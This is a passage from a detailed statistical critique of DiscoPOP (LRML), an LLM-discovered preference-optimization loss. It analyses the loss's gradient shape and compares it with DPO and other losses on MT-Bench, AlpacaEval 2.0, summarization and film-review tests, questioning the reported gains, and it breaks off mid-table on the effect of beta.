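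All pairs share the same weights, so the average push matters more than the push on any one pair. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much ρ must vary between pairs for the average push to be upwards. Suppose the values of ρ are normally distributed around 0 and every pair responds equally to a change in the weights. With no spread, the average slope is +0.039. It reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 3 and is −0.011 at a standard deviation of 5. Above about 3, the average push is upwards but weaker than DPO's, whose average slope is −0.025 in all three cases.

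A standard deviation of 3 is small compared with the spread at the end of training. The DPO-trained Zephyr 7B Gemma has a mean ρ of about 32 on held-out pairs, with about 72% of them above 0. If the values are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 55. *zephyr-gemma-dpo*, the model card of another DPO run from the same SFT checkpoint, gives a mean βρ of 1.84 and 74% of pairs above 0, which leads to nearly the same estimate. These figures assume β = 0.05, which is unconfirmed for the second run. With this spread, only about 2% of pairs would lie in the rising interval. LRML could produce a different distribution, but the interval is narrow compared with how far ρ moves in this kind of training.

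Noise between batches probably helps too. Each update uses 128 pairs out of about 7,000, so the direction varies between updates, which spreads the values of ρ even when the average push is close to zero. Sakana AI also raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, or about 11 updates, so the early steps in the wrong direction were small.

Some pairs may still end up in the dip. A pair at ρ = −2.37 counts as misranked, so a loss that leaves pairs there should have a lower ranking accuracy, the share of pairs with ρ above 0. Lu and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out pairs for DPO, the hinge loss, PADLL and LRML, and found that LRML had the lowest. This is consistent with pairs ending up in the dip but does not prove it, since they did not show the ρ values of the misranked pairs. LRML still scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench.

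Lu and colleagues suggest that the unusual shape could help by adding randomness or by creating a curriculum, in which training moves some pairs before others. A curriculum could arise if pairs that are easy to move pass the maximum first and are then pushed strongly, while the others stay near the dip. They also propose that pairs with doubtful labels could get stuck in the dip. The formula fits both ideas, but it fits equally well with the rise being a small obstacle that training overcomes.

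### What the exponential part does for well-ranked pairs

Lu and colleagues explain the blend by its behaviour at the extremes of ρ. When ρ is large and positive, the blend is close to the exponential loss, which they say "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". When ρ is large and negative, it is close to the logistic loss, which they say handles moderate differences well.

The claim about positive ρ can be checked by comparing slopes. The slope of the exponential loss is −β · exp(−βρ), and that of the logistic loss is −β · exp(−βρ)/(1 + exp(−βρ)). The exponential slope is therefore larger by a factor of

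1 + exp(−βρ)

For positive ρ this factor is between 1 and 2. It is 1.78 at ρ = 5, 1.61 at 10, 1.37 at 20 and 1.14 at 40. The extra push is greatest for pairs ranked correctly by a small margin and fades as ρ grows, so it emphasizes smaller differences rather than larger ones. Beyond the maximum, the total push is strongest at about ρ = 4.8 and then fades as well.

The claim about the logistic loss is easier to support. For misranked pairs the same factor grows quickly, reaching about 149 at ρ = −100. If the exponential share is fixed, as in CELL, a few badly misranked pairs can dominate an update. LRML reduces that share to practically zero for such pairs, so the size of the slope never exceeds β, as in DPO.

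LRML therefore uses the exponential loss only where it is mild. Outside the transition, its gradient matches DPO's on misranked pairs and is up to twice as large as DPO's on well-ranked pairs.

### Comparison with PADLL

PADLL changes the balance between misranked and well-ranked pairs more directly, by weighting misranked pairs by 0.45 and well-ranked pairs by 0.9. The relative push on the two groups matters, but the common factor of 0.9 hardly does, because Adam cancels most of any constant factor. In two intermediate lines of their derivation, Lu and colleagues print τ instead of the 0.5 that halves the weight of misranked pairs. With τ = 0.05, those pairs would lose only 5% of their weight.

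The table gives this ratio for pairs at equal distances on either side of zero. At a distance of 10, for example, it is the size of the slope at ρ = −10 divided by the size of the slope at ρ = 10.

| Distance from ρ = 0 | DPO | LRML | PADLL | CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 2.31 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 1.36 | 5.42 |
| 40 | 7.39 | 6.51 | 3.69 | 32.5 |

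DPO always pushes misranked pairs harder than well-ranked ones, and CELL strengthens this tendency. LRML and PADLL weaken it, and close to zero they push well-ranked pairs harder. At a distance of 5 from zero, the ratio of the push on misranked pairs to the push on well-ranked pairs is almost the same for LRML and PADLL. PADLL halves the push on misranked pairs, while LRML mainly increases the push on well-ranked ones. Further out, PADLL's ratio remains half of DPO's, while LRML's approaches DPO's as the extra push from the exponential loss fades.

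GPT-4 gave possible labelling errors as the reason for the lower weight in PADLL. That reason could also apply to LRML, which leaves the push on most misranked pairs unchanged but makes it smaller relative to the push on the other pairs.

LRML and PADLL differ most clearly near ρ = 0, where PADLL pushes every pair upwards. Its slope at ρ = 0 is −0.0225, so its first update has the same direction as DPO's. If LRML and PADLL perform alike, the cause could be their shared balance of weights, and the rising interval might contribute nothing. Holding LRML's blending weight fixed during each update would test this, because it would remove the rising interval but keep a similar balance, with a ratio of 0.73 at a distance of 5. Lu and colleagues report no such run.

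## Reported gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0

Lu and colleagues tested the seven listed losses on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Only MT-Bench had been used to guide the search. LRML scored higher than DPO on both, but its lead on MT-Bench was tiny, and most of its leads on AlpacaEval were no larger than the differences between two models trained with DPO.

### MT-Bench: 4.5 points over 160 grades

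*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench to measure how well chatbots hold a conversation and follow instructions. The benchmark has 80 questions, ten in each of eight fields. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

GPT-4's judgements matched those of people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But on ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When given a reference solution, it still did so in 3 of 20. Zheng and colleagues also warn that grading one answer at a time, the method used in the search, may miss subtle differences between two models.

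LRML scored 7.916 and DPO 7.888, a lead for LRML of about 4.5 points in total over 160 grades. LRML ranked sixth among the seven losses, ahead of only PFL at 7.900. DBAQL scored highest, at 7.978.

Lu and colleagues also graded Hugging Face's official DPO model, Zephyr 7B Gemma, which scored 7.810, 0.078 less than their own DPO model. The gap between the two DPO models is almost three times LRML's lead over their own DPO model, and it equals the range of scores across the seven discovered losses, from 7.900 to 7.978.

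Selection alone could produce a list like this. Scores for the two DPO models and the two accidental repeats in the printed run differ by 0.08, 0.18 and 0.33, so 0.1 is a cautious guess for the standard deviation of a single score. With that deviation, if 100 losses were all equally good, the best seven scores would be about 0.15 to 0.25 above the average. The seven listed losses scored between 0.01 and 0.09 above DPO. At least for PADLL and DPO, Lu and colleagues listed the scores from the search instead of measuring them again.

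### How AlpacaEval 2.0 works

In AlpacaEval, the tested model and an opponent answer the same fixed set of single-turn instructions. For each pair of answers, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so two equally good models would each get 50%.

Lu and colleagues say that the set has 841 instructions. The correct number is 805, according to Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Lu and colleagues used the benchmark's own software and describe no changes to the instructions, so 841 is probably an error in the paper that didn't affect the scores.

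The AlpacaEval 2.0 results compare the trained models with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint and with a model listed as GPT-4, though the benchmark's default opponent is GPT-4 Turbo. A 7-billion-parameter model rarely beats GPT-4, so win rates against it are low. Win rates against the SFT checkpoint measure more directly what preference training added.

The judge tends to prefer long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They therefore fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

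probability of a win = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term reflects the general quality of the two models. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off for large differences. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The software calculates the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same change of prompt.

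The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The 0.98 figure comes from 38 models of widely differing quality, so it is weak evidence that AlpacaEval correctly ranks two models that differ by a point or two.

### The scores

The table gives win rates in per cent with the reported standard errors. "Official DPO" is Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B Gemma.

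| Loss | MT-Bench | Against GPT-4 | Against SFT | Against GPT-4, length-controlled | Against SFT, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 |
| Official DPO | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 75.75 ± 1.31 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 81.10 ± 1.21 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 |
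| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 79.32 ± 1.23 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 64.41 ± 0.34 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 71.75 ± 1.39 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 57.48 ± 0.34 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 72.06 ± 1.42 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 |

LRML, PADLL and AQFL scored higher than both DPO models in all four AlpacaEval columns. LRML had the highest score in only one of them, the length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint.

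Preference training made the answers longer, or at least made their length an advantage. Against the SFT checkpoint, length control lowers LRML's win rate from 79% to 65%, and the other models' win rates fall by a similar amount. Against GPT-4, length control raises the win rates slightly, which suggests that GPT-4's answers were even longer.

MT-Bench scores were poor predictors of AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates. All seven discovered losses beat DPO on MT-Bench, but four of them (DBAQL, AQL, CELL and PFL) fell below it on length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint. DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score of the seven but the lowest length-controlled win rate against that checkpoint. The pairwise KTO loss had the lowest MT-Bench score of the starting losses, 7.603, but the model trained with it won 12.57% of comparisons with GPT-4, more than the DPO model did.

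### Which gaps are clear

A standard error estimates how much a win rate would typically change with another set of similar instructions. LRML's win rate against GPT-4 is 13.21 − 11.23 = 1.98 points higher than DPO's. If the two results are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(1.02² + 0.97²) = 1.41, so the lead is 1.4 standard errors. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 16% of the time. Researchers usually look for a gap of about 2 standard errors, which would occur about 5% of the time.

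The next table does the same for each measure, with the gap between the two DPO models for comparison. The figures in brackets are the gaps measured in standard errors.

| Measure | LRML minus DPO | DPO minus official DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.028 | 0.078 |
| Against GPT-4 | 1.98 (1.4) | −0.76 (0.5) |
| Against GPT-4, length-controlled | 1.97 (2.1) | −1.92 (2.0) |
| Against SFT | 0.55 (0.3) | 2.97 (1.6) |
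| Against SFT, length-controlled | 1.84 (4.2) | 3.46 (6.8) |

The calculation treats the results as independent, but both models answered the same instructions. If they tended to do well on the same ones, the standard error of the difference would be smaller than calculated. A correlation of 0.5 between their results would raise the first gap from 1.4 to 2 standard errors. Comparing the models instruction by instruction would show how correlated the results are, but Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

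The lead of 1.84 points in the last row looks the clearest, at about 4 standard errors, but the standard errors in that column may be too small. They are about 0.3, compared with about 1.25 for the raw win rates, although both come from the same judgements. This is probably because the regression replaces the judge's preference on each instruction with a predicted probability, and the predictions vary much less than the preferences. The reported error seems to measure only how much the predictions vary between instructions. If so, it leaves out the uncertainty in the regression's coefficients, which are also estimated from the judge's preferences.

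The summarization test supports this reading. Lu and colleagues dropped the instruction term in that test, which makes the predicted probability the same for every text. The length-controlled errors all round to zero, but a real win rate measured on only 694 texts can't be that precise.

If the length-controlled win rates are about as uncertain as the raw ones, LRML's lead of 1.84 points is about 1 standard error instead of 4. LRML has almost no lead in raw win rate against the SFT checkpoint.

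### Two models trained with the same loss

AlpacaEval's documentation defines the standard error as the error of the average over instructions, so even a correct value would not include the variation between training runs. Two runs with the same loss can produce different models, because the order of the pairs and small numerical differences affect every update. Lu and colleagues give one score per loss on each measure and mention no repeated training runs.

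The two DPO models are the only direct evidence of this variation on AlpacaEval. Their length-controlled win rates against the SFT checkpoint differ by 3.46 points, almost twice LRML's lead over DPO. On the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, LRML scored 14.78 and the official DPO model 14.73, so LRML's lead there almost disappears when the official model is the baseline. The official model did better than the other DPO model against GPT-4 but worse against the SFT checkpoint.

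Hugging Face trained the official model separately, possibly with different hardware or software versions, so it may not be an exact repeat. One pair of models also gives only a rough idea of the usual variation. Still, when two models trained with the same loss differ this much, one run each of LRML and DPO isn't enough to tell which loss is better.

Repeating the runs would have required little compute or money. At about 4 GPU-hours each, five more runs of LRML and five of DPO would have taken 40 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the search's total. Evaluating one model on AlpacaEval costs less than $10, according to its documentation.

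### CELL as a test of the blending weight

Comparing CELL with LRML happens to test LRML's main feature, its blending weight. CELL combines the same two losses in fixed equal parts, so any difference between CELL and LRML must come from that weight or from chance.

CELL scored slightly higher than LRML on MT-Bench, 7.925 against 7.916. On AlpacaEval, it did worse than LRML in every column, and also worse than DPO. Its length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint was 57.48%, 7.7 points below LRML's 65.18%. That gap is more than twice the gap between the two DPO models. In the raw win rates against the SFT checkpoint, where the standard errors are easier to trust, LRML leads CELL by 7.52 points, or 4.0 standard errors. This is much better evidence of a real difference than LRML's lead over DPO, though it still rests on one training run for each loss.

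CELL's steep slope on misranked pairs is a plausible cause. If ρ were distributed as in the rough estimate for Zephyr 7B Gemma, about 0.8% of pairs would lie below −100, where CELL's slope is at least 75 times DPO's. Each update of 128 pairs would then include about one such pair, and its weight would be comparable to that of all the others combined. Training with CELL would raise ρ for such pairs, so the real number may be smaller.

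Neither LRML nor DPO has this problem, so the blending weight may mainly have prevented the exponential loss from doing harm. The experiment provides no evidence that the rising interval helped, because PADLL scored about as well as LRML without one.

### Choosing LRML after the held-out tests

A held-out test gives a fair estimate of a method's performance if the method was chosen before the results were known. The search used MT-Bench, where DBAQL scored highest, so AlpacaEval was a fair test of DBAQL. It scored below DPO in all four AlpacaEval columns, by as much as 8.94 points on the length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint.

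This result is odd, because DBAQL's code computes almost the same loss as DPO once the values of ρ have spread out. DBAQL starts with equal shares of the logistic and exponential losses, so its first updates differ from DPO's and may have sent training in a worse direction. If they didn't, the shortfall would mean that results vary between runs even more than the two DPO models suggest.

Lu and colleagues tested all seven losses on AlpacaEval, summarization and film reviews. They found that PADLL and LRML did consistently well, and named LRML DiscoPOP "because of its unconventional properties and performance". Sakana AI describes these held-out tests as a check against overfitting to MT-Bench, and says LRML got that name because it did well across benchmarks.

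The tests were therefore part of the selection. When several methods each get one noisy score, the best score is usually partly luck and overstates how good that method is. For seven equally good methods, the best score is on average 1.35 standard deviations above their true level. The scores of the two DPO models suggest a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint, so the best of seven would be about 3.3 points too high. LRML's score is 3.6 points above the average of the two DPO models, and luck and selection could account for nearly all of that gap.

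This rough calculation uses a single pair of models and probably overstates the problem. Lu and colleagues looked at several tasks, and a loss is less likely to be lucky on all of them. They also chose LRML partly for its strange shape, which isn't directly related to luck in the scores. But they considered only losses that had done well, so some upward bias remains. An unbiased estimate would need new training runs of LRML and DPO, done after the loss was chosen.

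### The state-of-the-art claim

Lu and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art performance" for DiscoPOP in their abstract, and they kept this wording in the version published at NeurIPS. In its announcement, Sakana AI calls DiscoPOP a new state-of-the-art algorithm that outperforms DPO and other existing methods.

Lu and colleagues are more careful in discussing the AlpacaEval results. They write that the differences among the top losses, LRML, PADLL and AQFL, are not significant, except on the length-controlled win rate against the SFT checkpoint, where LRML did best. Even that exception is doubtful, because LRML leads AQFL by 0.77 points, or 1.6 of the reported standard errors, and those errors are probably too small.

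The claim also depends on which losses were compared and how they were trained. On AlpacaEval, the older losses were DPO, the hinge loss and pairwise KTO. Lu and colleagues do not report AlpacaEval results for the squared loss, and they did not tune the training settings for individual losses.

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO and two other losses over a wide range of settings, using about 86,000 GPU-hours. The three losses had similar average scores at their best settings. But DPO's score fell sharply between its best run and the run at the bottom of its top quarter, more sharply than the other two. A comparison with DPO at one setting can therefore make another loss look better than it would against a well-tuned DPO.

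The fixed settings gave DPO an advantage because they came from a Hugging Face recipe made for it, but LRML also benefited because the search selected its candidates at those same settings. The results support the conclusion that LRML can match DPO and may do slightly better with this model, dataset and β.

### The two benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now treat MT-Bench mainly as an early standard for using language models as judges. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better judge models, cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as benchmarks that established scalable ways to evaluate models.

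AlpacaEval 2.0 is still used to compare preference losses on small models. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call it widely used and combine it with Arena-Hard, another benchmark where a language model compares answers. Their main table omits MT-Bench. Unlike Lu and colleagues, they tuned the settings of each loss and compared the losses in four combinations of model and dataset.

Their results show how much a ranking can depend on the combination of starting model and dataset. With one dataset, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 39.0%, compared with 35.9% for the squared loss. With another dataset and the same starting model, the squared loss was ahead, 48.0% to 46.6%. The AlpacaEval results for LRML cover only one such combination.

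AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and has none of the frontier models of 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software company Klu. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope still includes the benchmark, with the same 805 instructions and a GPT-4 Turbo judge, but its *alpaca eval* page says it doesn't support length control. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends the benchmark as a quick, cheap check during development but advises against using it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model, because the judge may favour style over factual accuracy and the instructions may not represent advanced uses.

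Jakob Foerster, one of the senior researchers behind DiscoPOP, later co-wrote *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* with Alfano, Sapora and colleagues. The paper describes tests on language models as expensive, noisy and dependent on factors such as model size and training settings. It instead compares preference losses on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where experiments are cheaper and easier to control.

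## Summarization and film-review sentiment

For the chat benchmarks, Lu and colleagues trained every model on the same roughly 7,000 preference pairs they had used in the search. They also trained models with the listed losses on summaries of Reddit posts and on short reviews of films. On summaries, LRML and DPO did about equally well. On film reviews, where the models were much smaller, LRML did slightly better than DPO at low values of β.

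### How the summarization test worked

Reddit users often summarize long posts under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In the TL;DR preference dataset, each prompt is a Reddit post and the two answers are summaries of it, one of which people preferred. Lu and colleagues took the first 10% of the dataset, about 8,000 pairs, and used each loss to train the same 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint as in the search.

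The training runs kept the settings from the search, including β = 0.05. They used four GPUs instead of eight, but doubled the number of steps before each update, so each update still used 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 pairs. Each run made two passes through the data, for about 125 updates, and took about 1.5 hours, or 6 GPU-hours.

Each trained model then summarized 694 test posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with two others of the same post, the one people had preferred in the dataset and the one the SFT checkpoint wrote. Lu and colleagues cut off each summary at its first line break to avoid nonsensical text. They calculated the win rates with AlpacaEval's software but gave GPT-4 a prompt that Rafailov and colleagues had written for summaries. An appendix describes the 694 samples as film reviews, probably by mistake, since the prompt is about summaries.

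The table gives the win rates in per cent. "Human choice" means the summary that people preferred.

| Measure | LRML | DPO | PADLL | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against human choice | 87.63 ± 1.10 | 88.27 ± 1.07 | 88.54 ± 1.05 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
| Against human choice, length-controlled | 81.88 ± 0.00 | 82.82 ± 0.00 | 76.13 ± 0.00 | 63.41 ± 0.00 |
| Against SFT | 53.46 ± 1.52 | 54.38 ± 1.52 | 55.34 ± 1.52 | 53.03 ± 1.52 |
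| Against SFT, length-controlled | 55.10 ± 0.00 | 54.64 ± 0.00 | 55.64 ± 0.00 | 54.11 ± 0.00 |

### LRML and DPO are too close to separate

LRML is behind DPO by 0.64, 0.94 and 0.92 points on the first three measures and ahead by 0.46 on the fourth. In the two raw win rates, the gap is smaller than either model's stated error. Each gap is about 0.4 standard errors of the difference, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the gaps would still be only about 0.6 standard errors.

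PADLL's raw win rates are also too close to LRML's to separate them. Against the SFT checkpoint, PADLL's win rate is 1.88 points higher than LRML's, which is more than the stated error of 1.52 but only 0.9 standard errors of the difference. Among these four losses, LRML's only clear lead in raw win rate is over the hinge loss against the human choice, by 4.61 points or 2.7 standard errors. Against the SFT checkpoint, its lead over the hinge loss is only 0.43 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, as on AlpacaEval.

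LRML ranked second or third on every measure among the ten losses that Lu and colleagues tested on summaries. PADLL ranked first on three measures but sixth on the length-controlled win rate against the human choice. AQFL, one of the top three losses on AlpacaEval, won only 49.56% of its comparisons with the SFT checkpoint.

### Why the test had little room to separate losses

Most of the success behind the win rates of almost 90% comes from the starting model rather than from preference training. The model trained with PFL won only 44.12% of its comparisons with the SFT checkpoint, yet it won 79.84% of those with the human choice. The SFT checkpoint would probably have beaten the human choice at least as often, although Lu and colleagues do not report its score.

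LRML won 53.46% of summarization comparisons against the SFT checkpoint, 2.3 standard errors above 50%. It won 79.27% against the same checkpoint on AlpacaEval. A possible reason for the smaller gain on summarization is that GPT-4, the judge, already preferred the checkpoint's summaries to the ones people had chosen. If so, training the model to favour people's choices could do little to raise its win rate.

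The small gain makes the test a weak way to rank losses. It is better suited to detecting a loss that fails on new data, and LRML did not fail. PFL and AQL did worse, producing models that lost to the checkpoint they started from.

### Errors of 0.00 and other problems with length control

Lu and colleagues say the errors of 0.00 are values below 0.001 that they rounded down. They dropped the instruction term from AlpacaEval's regression because they had no measure of how difficult each post was to summarize. With length control, only the model term is left, so the predicted probability of a win is the same for all 694 posts. That probably explains the tiny errors, which do not reflect how uncertain the model term is. If the raw errors are used instead, DPO's lead of 0.94 points is about 0.6 standard errors and LRML's lead of 0.46 points is about 0.2.

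Length control itself may also work poorly here. It lowered the win rate against the human choice for all ten losses, probably because the models wrote longer summaries than the ones people had chosen. But the reductions varied widely, from 5 points for pairwise KTO to 20 points for the hinge loss. Dubois and colleagues measure length by

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

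and the correction predicts what would happen if this value were zero. The prediction is reliable only if some of the model's summaries are about as long as the opponent's. Suppose instead that the differences mostly lie between one and three standard deviations, with the model's summaries always longer. The values then run from 0.76 to 0.995, and the regression has to extrapolate far outside the data. It can't easily tell a better model from a wordier one in that case. Lu and colleagues do not report the lengths of the summaries, so the 18-point gap between LRML and the hinge loss after length control is hard to interpret.

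Pairwise KTO and AQL both have a length-controlled win rate of exactly 50.0% against the SFT checkpoint, though their raw win rates are 51.15% and 46.00%. This requires a model term of zero. Two separately trained models are unlikely to both reach zero by chance, so the software may have failed to fit the term or shrunk it to zero. LRML leads DPO on summaries only on this measure.

### How the film-review test worked

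In the film-review test, a model receives the first two to eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a review from the film website IMDb and has to continue it in a positive tone. A separate network called a sentiment classifier, rather than a language model, judges whether the continuation is positive or negative, and Lu and colleagues use its score as the reward.

The starting model was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version has only about 1.5 billion parameters. This copy had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews, so it could write in their style before preference training began.

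Lu and colleagues trained the model for three passes over a public set of preference pairs, with 64 pairs in each update. The initial learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the peak rate for the 7-billion-parameter model. One run took about half an hour on four GPUs.

The researchers repeated the training at nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, using the published formula with τ for LRML. LRML runs at 0.01, 2.5 and 5 failed, so the plots cover only the six values from 0.025 to 1.0. Each trained model then generated continuations of up to 60 tokens. The reported reward and KL divergence are averages over ten rounds of generation with different random seeds.

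### Reading a plot of reward against KL divergence

Each point in the plot is one trained model. Its height is the average reward, and its horizontal position is the KL divergence from the reference model. Models near the top write positive reviews. Those on the left have changed little in other ways, while those on the right have moved further from the reference model and might, for instance, have learned to write the same enthusiastic sentence every time.

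One model is clearly better than another if it has a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. If both are higher, the comparison depends on how much extra divergence is acceptable for the extra reward. A sweep over β helps because it gives a series of points for each loss. If one loss's points form a curve above the other's, models trained with that loss get a higher reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model.

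A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are positive, and training raises that share to p but changes nothing else. The KL divergence for a whole review is then

p · log(p/0.5) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/0.5)

which is 0.37 for p = 90%, 0.49 for 95% and 0.60 for 98%. No model could reach those shares with less drift. A model with 95% positive reviews and a KL divergence of 1.2 would therefore have spent more than half of its drift on changes that did not make its reviews any more positive. The KL axis in the plots runs from 0 to 1.4, but Lu and colleagues do not specify whether they measure the divergence per review or per token, so these figures may not apply directly to their models.

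### Results for β from 0.025 to 1.0

Lu and colleagues give the results as plots with short descriptions and do not list the values. The next table summarizes their descriptions.

| β | LRML compared with DPO | LRML compared with the hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Higher reward, lower KL divergence | Not described |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | Higher reward, lower KL divergence | Slightly higher reward |
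| 0.25 | Not described | Not described |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | Generally higher reward | Similar trend as β grows |

The differences in reward are small. The reward axis runs only from 0.86 to 0.98, so every model in the plots writes mostly positive reviews. Lu and colleagues describe LRML's lead over DPO, the hinge loss, AQFL and PADLL as slight.

With both DPO and LRML, the models trained at β values of 0.5 and 1.0 had lower rewards and drifted further from the reference model than those trained at smaller values. The greater drift is surprising, because a larger β should keep a model closer to the reference model and lower its reward somewhat. Lu and colleagues describe a second plot as showing "increased KL-Divergence and rewards" at these values, which seems to contradict the lower rewards but may just be loosely worded.

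"Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models" does not explain why a larger β went with more drift. One possible cause is that DPO limits drift only through ρ, which depends on the answers in the training pairs, while the KL divergence depends on texts the model writes. A model can keep ρ moderate on the pairs and still change its own writing a lot. A large β also concentrates training on a few pairs. At β = 1, DPO gives a pair at ρ = −5 a weight of 0.993 and a pair at ρ = 5 a weight of 0.007, so the remaining misranked pairs determine most of each update. The AdamW optimizer rescales the updates, so they need not shrink when most pairs have almost no weight. Testing these explanations would require the ρ values and the KL divergence from each run.

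Whatever the cause, 0.5 and 1.0 were poor choices of β here, because the models drifted further without improving. The two losses should be compared at their best settings. If DPO's best setting was one of the three lowest values, LRML's best model was better than DPO's, because LRML did better at each of those values. This comparison is stronger than those on AlpacaEval and summaries, which used only one setting for each loss.

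The ten rounds of generation make each point in the plots more precise, but all ten use the same trained model, so a difference between the losses could be due to chance variation between training runs. If the two losses were equally good and the runs independent, LRML would have the higher reward at all three low values of β one time in eight.

### What a sentiment score can measure

The search selected losses by GPT-4's grades, and GPT-4 models also graded the chat and summarization tests. A loss that made models write in a style GPT-4 grades highly could therefore do well in the search and on both tests. A sentiment classifier scores the film reviews, so GPT-4's grading can't explain LRML's lead there. The film-review test also measures drift directly, unlike the other tests.

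The main weakness of the film-review test is its narrow goal. A 60-token review can be positive without being accurate, useful or even coherent, and the classifier rewards only the tone. Chat models have to follow instructions and balance several aims at once. Lu and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-2, which was then five years old. A loss that suits GPT-2 at a high learning rate may behave differently in a larger model.

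### The claim of higher reward with less drift

Sakana AI announced that DiscoPOP achieves "a higher score (Reward) while deviating less from the base model" than existing methods such as DPO. The film-review results support this comparison with DPO for GPT-2 at β from 0.025 to 0.1, with one model trained at each setting. Lu and colleagues describe only a higher reward than with the hinge loss, and only at β values of 0.05 and 0.1.

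Sakana AI presents the result as one that holds on other tasks and in various settings, and writes that LRML did well across numerous benchmarks, datasets and base models. The experiments used only two base models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint. Lu and colleagues report no KL divergence for the larger one, so it is unknown whether LRML drifts less than DPO in a model of that size. The summarization results do not support a general claim of higher quality either, because DPO scored slightly higher on three of the four measures.

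Running the film-review test five times with each loss at each of the three low values of β would show whether LRML's lead is larger than the variation between runs. This would take 30 runs and only about 60 GPU-hours. Lu and colleagues provide scripts for both tests in their code repository.

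## What happens when beta changes

Lu and colleagues varied β only in the film-review test. Of the nine values they tried, LRML failed at the lowest, 0.01, and the two highest, 2.5 and 5.

### Why β altered the shape of the loss

In DPO, β and ρ appear only as the product βρ. Doubling β halves the loss curve's width along the ρ axis but leaves its heights unchanged. The hinge and exponential losses behave the same way, so tuning β doesn't change any of these losses as a function of βρ.

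GPT-4 received scores only at β = 0.05, so the scores could not show whether a loss preserved this property. GPT-4 left β out of LRML's blending weight, so changing β stretches or shrinks the logistic and exponential curves along the ρ axis but does not affect the switch between them.

Lu and colleagues warn that a loss whose shape depends on β may fail to converge or may collapse. They therefore used the rewritten formula for the film-review test, with σ(βρ/τ) as the blending weight and τ = 0.05. PADLL and CELL needed no correction.

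Lu and colleagues propose that future searches require the language model to multiply ρ by β before any other calculation. Another option is to score each candidate at two or three values of β. This would double or triple the amount of training but reveal losses that work at only one setting.

### The generated code and the rewritten formula

Setting τ equal to β in the rewritten formula turns σ(βρ/τ) into σ(ρ), the term used in the generated code. Running the generated code at β = 0.5 is therefore the same as running the rewritten formula at β = 0.5 and τ = 0.5.

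At ρ = 0, the slope of the generated code is

0.0767 − 0.75β

The first term, from the changing shares of the two losses, does not depend on β. The second, from their slopes, becomes more negative as β increases. The total is positive at β = 0.05 but negative once β exceeds 0.102. By about β = 0.11, the loss falls everywhere.

In the rewritten formula, the slope at ρ = 0 is

β · (0.0767/τ − 0.75)

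which is 0.784β when τ = 0.05. It is positive at every β, so the loss always rises at the starting point. The rising interval, which runs from −2.37 to 1.44 at β = 0.05, now runs from −0.119/β to 0.072/β.

| β | Rising interval in ρ, rewritten formula | Width | Slope at ρ = 0, rewritten formula | Slope at ρ = 0, generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 to 7.2 | 19.1 | +0.008 | +0.069 |
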